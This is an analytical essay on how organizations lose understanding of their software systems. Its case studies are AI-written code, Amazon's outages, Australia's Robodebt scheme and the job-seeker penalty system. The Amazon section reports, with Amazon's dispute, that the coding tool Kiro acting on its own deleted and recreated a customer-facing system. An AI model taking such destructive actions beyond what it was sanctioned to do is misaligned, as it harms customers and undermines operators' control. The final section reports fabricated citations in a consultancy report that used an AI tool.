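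Such accounts can't show how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues don't report how many sources made each point. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams that had no trouble. Publications peaked in March 2026, a month after the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey popularized "cognitive debt" in a blog post, and many of the accounts were responses to her. The review is more useful as a list of signs to test. It also cites a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which participants who relied on AI completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining them and at applying what they had learned to other tasks.

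### Testing comprehension directly

Ginac would measure comprehension by asking maintainers, without AI tools, to explain how a part of the system behaves, predict the effect of a change, and diagnose a planted fault. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, suggests similar tests for students, including asking them to modify their code some time after they wrote it. The delay helps show whether they still understand the code after the AI session ends.

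At the agency that refused Ines Holm's heating allowance, a tester could give a maintainer her four payments and ask what average the program would calculate. The tester might then ask which applicants would gain if the program counted wages by the weeks worked. Finally, the tester could change a copy of the program to divide by four instead of three, and see how long the maintainer takes to find out why the averages are too low.

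An agency should also ask what authorizes the program to count wages by payment date, a question Ginac's tasks leave out. Mahmoud's definition of comprehension debt covers it, since it includes the ability to justify software as well as to explain, test and modify it. One practitioner whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed suggests measuring the proportion of a system's rules whose rationale nobody knows.

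The results can give a rough figure for comprehension debt. Suppose the tester picks 40 rules from the program and examines every maintainer on each one. A rule counts as explained if at least one maintainer passes. If ten rules are left unexplained, the debt in that sample is 25%.

The accuracy of that figure depends on how complete the list of rules is. A tester at Ginac's payment service would probably have included the check for duplicate payments but not the place where the service creates the key. Choosing code that has changed a lot would make such omissions less likely. Another practitioner in the review recommends auditing frequently changed files every quarter, noting which ones AI wrote and testing whether two engineers can explain each. Requiring two protects the organization if one leaves.

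The tester has to be in the room to make sure staff don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot after explicit warnings. Staff will also hide what they don't know if managers use the scores to judge them, so Tavantzis and colleagues recommend reporting results only for the team as a whole. An auditor loses little by this, because they are looking for rules that nobody can explain.

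Ginac also proposes a less demanding exercise that could become part of ordinary work. Before installing a change with wide effects, the maintainer responsible for it says what the change would do if a specific failure occurred, such as the payroll feed sending every payment twice. The organization learns about both the change and how well the maintainer understands it.

### Time to diagnosis

Comprehension tests take up staff time, so a measure that organizations already record would be useful. Ginac proposes one based on two intervals. Time to detection runs from the start of a fault until an alert fires or a person notices something wrong. Time to diagnosis runs from that moment until someone identifies the cause. Time to detection depends mostly on monitoring tools, which work equally well whether or not anyone understands the system, while time to diagnosis depends on people's ability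 to reason about the system.

Ginac predicts that organizations that rely heavily on AI-written code will take longer to diagnose failures that fall outside what any maintainer currently knows. He expects detection times and the number of defects to stay the same. Knight's trading failure partly fit this pattern, but its account mixed trades from several sources, which would have slowed even a team that knew the router well. Ginac therefore wants to compare organizations with similar systems, monitoring, staff turnover and experience of incidents.

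The prediction would fail if heavy users of AI did as well on comprehension tests as light users, if they did worse but diagnosed unfamiliar failures just as quickly, or if other differences between the organizations explained the whole delay. Nobody has run such a study. It would be hard to do from old incident reports, because researchers need to know what each maintainer understood before the failure. Ginac would accept a change history that shows who had worked out the code involved, but a comprehension test beforehand would be more convincing.

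Organizations that want to use this measure should record the time to diagnosis separately. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues track the average time to recovery instead, but that includes the repair, and a team can often restore service by undoing an update without learning what was wrong with it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organizations had suffered outages from AI code, but counts of failures like this don't show how long teams took to find the causes.

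A wrongly refused benefit may never trigger an alert. For an agency like Holm's, a closer equivalent would be the time between a complaint and an explanation that someone has checked.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

Ginac illustrates his argument with incidents at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026. Press reports linked both to AI coding tools, but Amazon disputes those reports.

In the Financial Times's version of the December incident, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes on its own, and it deleted and recreated a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours. The tool reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to approve its changes.

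Amazon says the incident happened because someone had misconfigured access permissions, and that this mistake could have caused the same problem with any tool or none. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

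In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the second did not.

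Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code played no part in any of them. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day program that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. The denial and the report could both be true if the reviews applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI.

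Amazon knows far more about these incidents than its critics do, so its account deserves some weight. The deleted line shows that someone at the company suspected AI had played a larger role, but not that the suspicion was right. Even on Amazon's account, the wiki case resembles the Tokyo Stock Exchange failure, in which engineers trusted a manual that described an older machine, except that at Amazon an AI tool read the outdated page for the engineer.

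As Ginac points out, the argument over who wrote the code doesn't settle whether anyone understood it. The engineer may have lacked the knowledge to see that the advice was wrong, or may have been in a hurry. Peer review and a corrected wiki make a repeat less likely, but neither tests what the staff know. The published accounts also don't break down the six-hour outage into detection, diagnosis and repair, so the outage can't be used to test Ginac's prediction.

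### Can AI restore the understanding?

AI can also explain code, which is a serious objection to much of this argument. Given the complaints about duplicate charges and the change history, a current model might well find the moved key before the engineer who designed the check does.

Asking for explanations can also help people learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, two participants let the assistant write their code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They scored 86%, the highest of any group, and took only about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Two people are too few to establish much, but their results suggest that how people use AI matters as much as whether they use it.

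Mahmoud describes a review of 31 studies on AI explanations of code. The review found that some explanations were useful and tailored, but others were inaccurate or unclear. Novices had trouble asking good questions and judging the answers. Models have improved quickly, so errors are probably rarer now, but someone who doesn't know the system still has little to check an answer against.

An agency can check an AI's explanation of what its program does by applying the rule as the AI states it to, for example, fifty old applications and comparing the results with the program's. This test doesn't work for an explanation of why the rule exists. If nobody recorded the reason for counting wages by payment date, a model can only guess, and one practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that it may "invent a confident-sounding reason".

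AI could reduce this problem in future, because people usually give coding agents written instructions. An agency that stores those instructions with each code change, along with the regulation they are meant to implement, would have a better record of its reasons than many programmers left when they wrote code by hand.

If AI tools become good at finding faults, time to diagnosis may stop being a useful sign of lost comprehension. An organization could repair every failure within minutes even if no one on staff could explain the system. That might be acceptable for an online shop, but an official who defends Holm's refusal before a tribunal has to know whether the AI's explanation is correct. Her agency could run its comprehension tests twice, with AI and without it, and the difference between the scores would show how much the agency's explanations depend on the tool.

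## Robodebt: knowledge that existed but did not change decisions

A comprehension test can show that staff understand a system, but not that anyone acts on what they know. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme reclaimed welfare payments using a calculation that the government's own lawyers had questioned in 2014. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

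### How the calculation worked

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the scheme. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. But the tax office held only the total each employer had paid them over a period, often the whole financial year.

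Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, a letter told the person to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed that the employer's total was correct, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as that fortnight's income.

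Take a seasonal worker who earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. For the next 13 she earns nothing, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by half of any income above $100, the software would calculate an overpayment for each fortnight on benefit:

(1,000 − 100) ÷ 2 = 450

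Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to $6,435. She owes nothing.

The average would have been right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. It would not have harmed the seasonal worker either if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, because the software would have spread her wages over only those 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

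### Whether this was loss of comprehension

The averaging rule was easy to state, and anyone with a calculator could redo the seasonal worker's debt. Human Services also had a good idea of how badly the rule performed. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

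Parts of the software were harder to follow, and Human Services' own compliance officers struggled with it. It sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Fixing all these faults would still have left the seasonal worker with a debt of $5,850.

Human Services could not justify its rule, because no law allowed it to treat an average, without other evidence, as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Institutional comprehension includes the ability to justify a rule, so the department never fully had that comprehension. More training for its programmers would not have helped, because there was no justification for them to learn.

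It matters who knew this. An organization may keep a bad rule because nobody knows what is wrong with it, because the people who know work in a different unit from those who decide, or because someone hides or ignores the problem. All three happened at different times during Robodebt.

### What nobody knew

Compliance officials at Human Services proposed the scheme in June 2014. Their paper said legislation was no barrier and cited a section of the Act that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two officials most involved, neither of them a lawyer, knew at the time that their plan was unlawful.

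Human Services' lawyers could have corrected them if someone had asked whether averaging was lawful. The department requested legal advice three times in 2015, SBS reports, but never explicitly asked that question. It still had no advice on that point in January 2017, when thousands of people had already received debts.

The penalty is a clearer case of something nobody knew. To charge it, Human Services needed proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody seems to have considered the need for this proof, which would include the lawyers and the ministers. Frontline officers also could not have known about some of the software faults before launch, because nobody had tested the screens with users. Ignorance was no longer an excuse after December 2016, when the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations,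 wrote to the responsible minister about the penalty, the averaging and the technical faults.

### What some people knew and others did not

Lawyers at Social Services had examined the averaging plan by the end of 2014. They wrote that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The wording is cautious, but a former director of the department told the inquiry that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen".

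Social Services usually didn't share legal advice unless another department asked for it, to keep the advice legally privileged. The Royal Commission doubted this reasoning because the privilege belongs to the government as a whole. SBS reports that a Social Services lawyer later reviewed the files and found no evidence that the department had given the 2014 advice to Human Services before the scheme began.

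In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services about the legal objection in an emailed list of concerns. Two compliance officials at Human Services testified that they had not known about the advice, but the Royal Commission concluded that both had seen the list.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the new process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then more senior managers. Briefings to the minister that year left out the concerns of frontline staff like her, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

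Knowledge also did not reach new leaders. Renée Leon, who became secretary (the top official) of Human Services in late 2017, told the Royal Commission that she had asked the department's chief counsel more than once whether the program was lawful and had been told it was. Officials told Michael Keenan, who became minister that December, that its legal basis was "sound". The Royal Commission faulted him for not checking further, because he knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts.

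### What people knew and withheld or ignored

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, received a briefing paper that said the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March said it didn't. The proposal did not mention averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately tried to mislead Cabinet.

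The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while that proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found, on the balance of probabilities, that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corruption.

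The Royal Commission had criticized Morrison for not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. In a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, he replied that he had relied on incorrect advice from the departments. A minister can't check every legal claim, but this one contradicted a paper he had signed a month earlier.

Human Services also had results from a 2015 trial in which about 60% of people never responded to the department's letters. This meant most debts would probably be based on averages. Staff drafted a briefing for the department's secretary, but an email that November said it would not go to her. The inquiry could not establish whether she heard the results some other way.

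The legal advice changed in January 2017, when a Social Services lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort" if someone did not provide their income details. She cited no legislation or court decision, and the Royal Commission found that a colleague had pressured her. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts much of the blame on the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

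That same month a Centrelink whistleblower said officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. So an officer who had the seasonal worker's payslips on file might have been unable to use them. Human Services publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it was introducing a manual check before staff calculated averaged debts. The minister, Alan Tudge, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. He improved some of its procedures but kept the averaging.

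The motive was mostly money. The government had budgeted for $4.772 billion in savings, and officials were under intense pressure to deliver them. The scheme eventually cost about $565 million more than it saved.

Ignorance and poor communication can explain much of how Robodebt began, but not why it continued. The Royal Commission considered it apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* imply that about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came later.

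### Signs before the scheme ended

In July 2018, officials at Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful. The firm advised in a draft dated 14 August that it was not. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear, just forget* (2022) reports that the inquiry heard the draft was potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme and that the firm saw little room to soften it. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalized. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that the department's secretary said she first learned of the advice in November 2019.

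Recommendation 19.5 would give Social Services three months to finalize such a draft or record why it decided not to. Under that rule, the Clayton Utz draft would have been overdue by mid-November 2018, a year before the government stopped averaging. An auditor could count the overdue drafts and check the department's list against law firms' invoices, in case an unfavourable draft had been left off.

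Organizations sometimes act on draft advice. In March 2019 the government's own solicitors sent Human Services a draft that was also unfavorable to averaging. The department followed the draft's suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, but took five months to prepare and send the request.

The tribunal rulings were an earlier warning. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt. He told Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. When the department lost cases like this, it generally corrected the individual debt and kept averaging for everyone else.

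The department did not appeal Carney's ruling, in which its lawyers had found no legal error. Its head of appeals admitted never having read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney testified that the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, as The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports. But the tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, and an appeal would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.

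Human Services argued that it could disregard such rulings because not all tribunal members agreed with them. An agency shouldn't have to change a national program after every loss, since many depend on one person's circumstances. But if the department thought Carney was wrong about the law, the obvious way to settle the matter was to appeal. A useful measure is how many times an agency loses on a point of law and neither appeals nor changes its rule.

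In Recommendation 20.1, the Royal Commission asked Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, to identify important tribunal cases and bring them to the attention of senior officials in both departments. This would help when the right people haven't heard about a ruling. It might not have changed much in 2017, because the department's chief counsel had received a summary of Carney's ruling by 18 May. The commission also recommended publishing the rulings, which would have made them harder to ignore.

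Another sign was that staff could not justify a debt to the person who supposedly owed it. The notices did not explain the calculation, and even people who had been overpaid could not get clear information about how much they owed and why. Human Services had deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the first letters. If the seasonal worker had reached an officer and asked which fortnight she had earned $1,000 in while on benefit, the officer could not have named one.

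An auditor could ask that question about a sample of fifty debts and count those for which the average is the only evidence. This check needs no legal training and would have been possible as soon as the first debts went out.

Staff warnings are worth counting separately. On 25 January 2017 the secretary of Human Services emailed staff that there had been no change in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor emailed her the same day, describing "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months", as quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Royal Commission found that the secretary failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

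In Recommendation 13.2, the Royal Commission called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and for managers to review it and respond. An auditor should check whether each reply addresses the objection, since a polite acknowledgment would count as a response. The Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical, but the auditor should not dismiss a warning because few people made it, since even a lone officer's objection can be correct.

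The answers to the Ombudsman were themselves reason for suspicion. In February 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked Social Services for the legal basis for averaging. Social Services sent the new advice that supported averaging but withheld the 2014 advice. After the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, it sent both and said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the original concerns. The supposed adjustment, a chance for people to correct the tax office's figures, had been part of the plan from the start.

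When an agency changes its legal position, an auditor can ask what changed in the law or the system and check the design documents for the change. In Robodebt, nothing relevant had changed. The Ombudsman already had the 2015 briefing paper, which mentioned the need for legislation, but decided not to question the scheme's legality in the published report. Ministers and officials then cited that report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

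Recommendation 21.1 would legally require department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The duty should make it riskier to withhold a document, but an Ombudsman must still be willing to challenge a poor answer.

### What the Amato orders changed

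Averaging ended only because of litigation. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove the debt. Human Services chose to recalculate it from other evidence and reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging.

In June, Deanna Amato brought a second case with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Centrelink claimed that she owed $2,754 from a period of study in 2012. It had sent its letters to an old address (Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer*, 2019), and she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund. Carney (2019) puts the refund at $1,709.87.

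The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. It conceded Amato's case shortly before the hearing, and on 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) reports that the court declared Amato's debt "not validly made" and found no basis for the penalty or the seizure of her refund.

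The orders came after the government had decided to stop averaging, concerned only one person's debt, and did not follow a contested trial. They mattered because a court had now publicly declared what Social Services' lawyers had warned about five years earlier, so officials could no longer treat the problem as a difference of opinion among lawyers. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement and made a broader declaration. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* explains that, subject to certain circumstances, the declaration covered all debts that relied solely on averaged tax data.

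### What a technical test would have missed

If a tester had asked Human Services staff what the program would do with the seasonal worker's $26,000, the staff could have predicted the $1,000 average and worked out the debt. They could also have said that using exact employment dates would remove the debt. By that measure, the averaging rule would have added nothing to the department's comprehension debt.

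The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation shows that this is a real danger. Investigators concluded that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and were satisfied that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available to it. But for the seasonal worker, that information was an annual total, which cannot show what she earned in any fortnight.

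As with Ines Holm's payment dates, the tester also has to ask which law authorizes the rule. The tester should ask the operations staff, the lawyers and the managers separately. In early 2015, some officials would have said that no new law was needed, while lawyers at Social Services said the opposite. An average score across the two departments would have hidden that disagreement. Checking rules against the law mattered again in Australia's later failures over job-seeker penalties.

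The tester then needs to find out what happened to the objections, for example by tracing ten serious ones to see whether each reached someone with the power to stop the system. If an objection never reached such a person, the organization has a communication problem. If it did, and that person neither acted nor gave a reason, better communication won't help, and someone outside the organization needs to see the objection too.

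The objections should come from outside sources where possible, such as tribunal files and law firms' invoices, because people who ignore a warning are unlikely to add it to a register. Missing records also count as findings. Officials kept no minutes of the first meetings between the two departments in October 2014, and nobody recorded why the Clayton Utz advice was left unfinished.

The Royal Commission also recommended publishing business rules and considering a body to audit automated decisions. But by early 2017, journalists and welfare groups had worked out how averaging produced false debts. They had not seen the 2014 legal advice or the tribunal rulings, which would have been far more useful to people contesting those debts.

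## Checking software rules against the law: Australia's job-seeker penalties

Robodebt's averaging rule lacked legal authority from the start. A rule can also start out lawful and lose its authority later, if Parliament changes the law and nobody updates the software. This happened in 2022 to Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a largely automated system that suspends, reduces and cancels job seekers' payments.

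The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the system, later hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system's rules matched the law. Deloitte could fully trace only 83 of the 368 rules. Its report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), measures in unusual detail how much understanding of the system had been lost, although the report had serious errors.

### How the penalties work

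Job seekers on income support must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private companies, called providers, set most of the tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone".

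There, a person who misses a task without a reasonable excuse loses one week's payment the first time and two weeks' payment the second. The third time, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks and apply again.

### A change in the law that never reached the software

When the TCF began in July 2018, the law required officials to cancel the payment after the third failure. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed the law's "must" to "may". Officials could then spare someone if the penalty would achieve nothing or was inappropriate, for example because the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

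The process stayed the same. An officer at Services Australia decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at once, and nobody considered whether cancellation was the right response. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these cancellations were unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) puts the total at 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people.

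DEWR's policy staff had thought the amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automatic cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to catching the problem. In April 2021 it asked what removing the word "must" would do and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia would not be affected. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman how it had reached its view.

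An auditor looking for risky code changes, like the one at Knight Capital, would have found none here because the code had not changed. The auditor would have had to start from the amendment to the law. For each amended section, someone should list the software rules that depend on it, name the person who checked each rule, and record the reason for leaving any rule unchanged. Another lawyer could then at least have challenged a recorded decision that the word "may" required no change to the software.

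### Why quality assurance missed it

DEWR tested its software before each release against business rules, which are written statements of what the software must do in a given situation. But code can pass such a test even when the rule is outdated, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that the tests also compared the system with the law. DEWR's other reviews mainly examined individual decisions and the work of providers.

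Services Australia's quality checks included whether legislation supported a decision, but the Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to have caught the error because the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. A separate team investigated cases where customers had come to serious harm, but a cancellation that followed the normal procedure would not have looked like poor administration.

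Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It didn't pause the cancellations until 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning, and it told the Ombudsman only in late November. As with the draft advice on Robodebt, an auditor could measure how long a department keeps applying a rule after a lawyer questions it.

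### How repairs made the code harder to understand

One part of the software wasn't updated when it should have been, but programmers changed other parts so often that staff lost track of them. A well-organized system of this kind keeps its rules together in a "rules engine", so staff can replace one without rewriting the rest of the program. Deloitte found that DEWR's programmers often hard-coded new conditions instead, writing them directly into the program. They also made emergency fixes that departed from the original design.

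Suppose the agency that refused Ines Holm's heating allowance keeps the income limit of 1,400 euros in its rules engine, and both the allowance program and the program that recovers overpayments read the limit from there. During an urgent repair, a programmer types 1,400 directly into the recovery program. Nothing goes wrong until the minister raises the limit to 1,500. The agency updates the rules engine and pays a household with an income of 1,450 euros. The recovery program, still using 1,400, then bills the household for the money.

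At DEWR, the consultants found duplicated functions, few explanatory comments, and rules scattered across several layers of code. Each policy change added more code. Interviewees said that IT staff often changed the penalty rules without consulting policy or legal colleagues. There was no map of the whole system, and some staff did not believe anyone could predict the full effects of a patch. Because budgets were tight, staff put off repairing known defects that did not directly affect payments. But Deloitte concluded that lack of money explained only part of the problem.

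In August and September 2023, DEWR fixed two errors that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone too long. The fixes introduced another error, which wrongly penalized 73 people before staff found it in February 2024. In May 2024, staff discovered that since 2018 the software had been moving some people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them. That error affected 88 people.

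According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline, of the two errors fixed in 2023, DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020, and the other followed policy changes in December 2020. This contradicts Deloitte's description of both as undetected for more than five years. Only the error found in May 2024 clearly stayed hidden that long.

IT staff knew about one error more than three years before the department's assurance work uncovered the wrongful penalties in July 2023. An auditor could have found it without a sophisticated test, by sorting the list of known defects by age and asking what each one did to people's payments. The defect lists that Deloitte saw in 2025 still included items with no clear owner or recorded solution.

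### Tracing 368 rules

Deloitte measured traceability between law and code in both directions. It started with legislation and policy and looked for matching business rules and code, which can reveal requirements that nobody built into the system. It also started with rules in the software and looked for their basis in legislation and policy, which can reveal rules that nobody authorized.

The technical team then gave each of the 368 rules it had identified one of four grades.

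| Grade | Meaning | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully met | The rule has a clear basis in law or policy, and the code applies it with minimal gaps | 83 | 22.55% |
| Partly met | The code applies only part of the rule, or law and policy don't fully support it | 192 | 52.17% |
| Not met | The rule has no support in law or policy, or the team could not find it in the system | 62 | 16.85% |
| No evidence | Neither documents nor code could confirm whether the system applies the rule | 31 | 8.42% |

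Even "fully met" does not prove that a rule is lawful, because a basis in policy was enough. When Parliament was about to change "must" to "may", DEWR told Services Australia that it would not change the process in its policy guide. After the law changed, a rule that cancelled payments automatically could still have matched that guide, and the code could have applied the rule exactly.

More than half the rules are graded "partly met", which reveals little about how serious the gaps are. A rule missing a minor detail could get the same grade as one missing an important safeguard.

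"Not met" can mean either that the code applies a rule with no basis in law or policy, or that it omits a rule the law requires. Holm's agency counts wages by payment date. If no law or policy supports this, the rule would be "not met" even though the code applies it perfectly, and the agency would need to get legal authority for it or stop using it. If the statute also exempted people leaving hospital from the income limit, but programmers had never built the exemption, that rule would be "not met" too, and a programmer would need to add it.

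A grade of "no evidence" shows that DEWR could not readily demonstrate what its system did. It doesn't prove that a rule is missing. The system was so complex that the technical team concentrated on one part of the software, the server-side interface that other programs use, and a rule might operate in another part.

The consultants could not fully trace 77% of the rules to the law, but this does not mean that 77% were unlawful. Some rules may have had no law to trace, because DEWR's catalogue mixed rules about job seekers with technical rules that kept the software running.

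Some gaps were clearly serious, though. Deloitte found that certain rules graded below "fully met" came directly from legislation, and saw no evidence that anyone was meeting those requirements outside the system. A count of these rules would be more useful to an auditor than the overall percentages, because these are the gaps most likely to leave people without a legal protection.

The team graded only the rules it had identified, so the percentages also leave out any legal duty that nobody had turned into a rule. The duty to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment may have been one of these. An auditor should also list the requirements in the statute itself and count those that have no rule.

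Deloitte warned that the missing documentation made the grading partly subjective, and advised readers to treat the figures as qualitative. Two decimal places make them look more exact than they are. If another reviewer moved 20 rules from "partly met" to "fully met", the fully met share would rise from about 23% to 28%.

A better version of the test would grade legal support and code separately, so Holm's payment-date rule would fail on law and pass on code. Two people would grade every rule without seeing each other's answers, and the auditor would publish how often they agreed.

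### Signs that staff could not explain or stop the system

When someone questioned a penalty, DEWR staff had to work backwards through the code and system records to find out how the software had produced it. Staff can eventually explain a case this way, but an agency that relies on reverse engineering cannot readily state its rules. The hours staff need to explain each case would be a useful measure of this problem.

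Deloitte also received no records showing that officials had exercised the discretion the law gave them. However, the Ombudsman describes Services Australia officers recording whether job seekers had a reasonable excuse, so people did make some decisions, though not the one the 2022 amendment had added.

One DEWR document listed 41 key decisions in the penalty process. Software made 30 of them alone and strongly influenced another seven, and people made the other four mostly by themselves. An auditor could compare such a list with the statute and mark each automated decision for which the law requires an official's judgment.

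Officials often told the consultants that human checks protected job seekers from wrongful penalties, but the system didn't work that way. As late as May 2025, senior officials directly responsible for the program did not know about the failures, even though the department's secretary had already acknowledged them publicly.

The most worrying sign was that DEWR tried to stop part of the system and did not fully succeed. On 24 September 2024 it decided to pause cancellations for people who had not reconnected with employment services within four weeks, but the software still cancelled payments for 45 people between October and December. An agency should be able to switch off a penalty even if it can't predict the effects of more complicated changes. It could practise this on a copy of the system, and an auditor could record how long automatic actions continue after the order to stop.

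A low error rate can hide all of this. Deloitte calculated that known defects had affected fewer than 0.01% of the cases the system processed, and compared this favorably with error rates of around 5% in manual data processing. But that figure includes only known errors and divides them by a huge number of cases, most of which involved no cancellation. It also leaves out the 985 cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful. For that type of cancellation, the error rate between April 2022 and July 2024 was effectively 100%, because the process never included the required decision.

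### How far to trust Deloitte's review

The first version of Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to the errors.

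Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version dated 26 September. On its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), DEWR mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte says in a note that it also corrected its summary of Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt. The firm refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports.

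In the corrected version, the consultants disclose that they used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help assess whether the code matched DEWR's requirements. They do not say that the model invented the references, and a DEWR spokesman declined to say whether the department believed AI had caused the errors. One critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the "core analysis". The department replied that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

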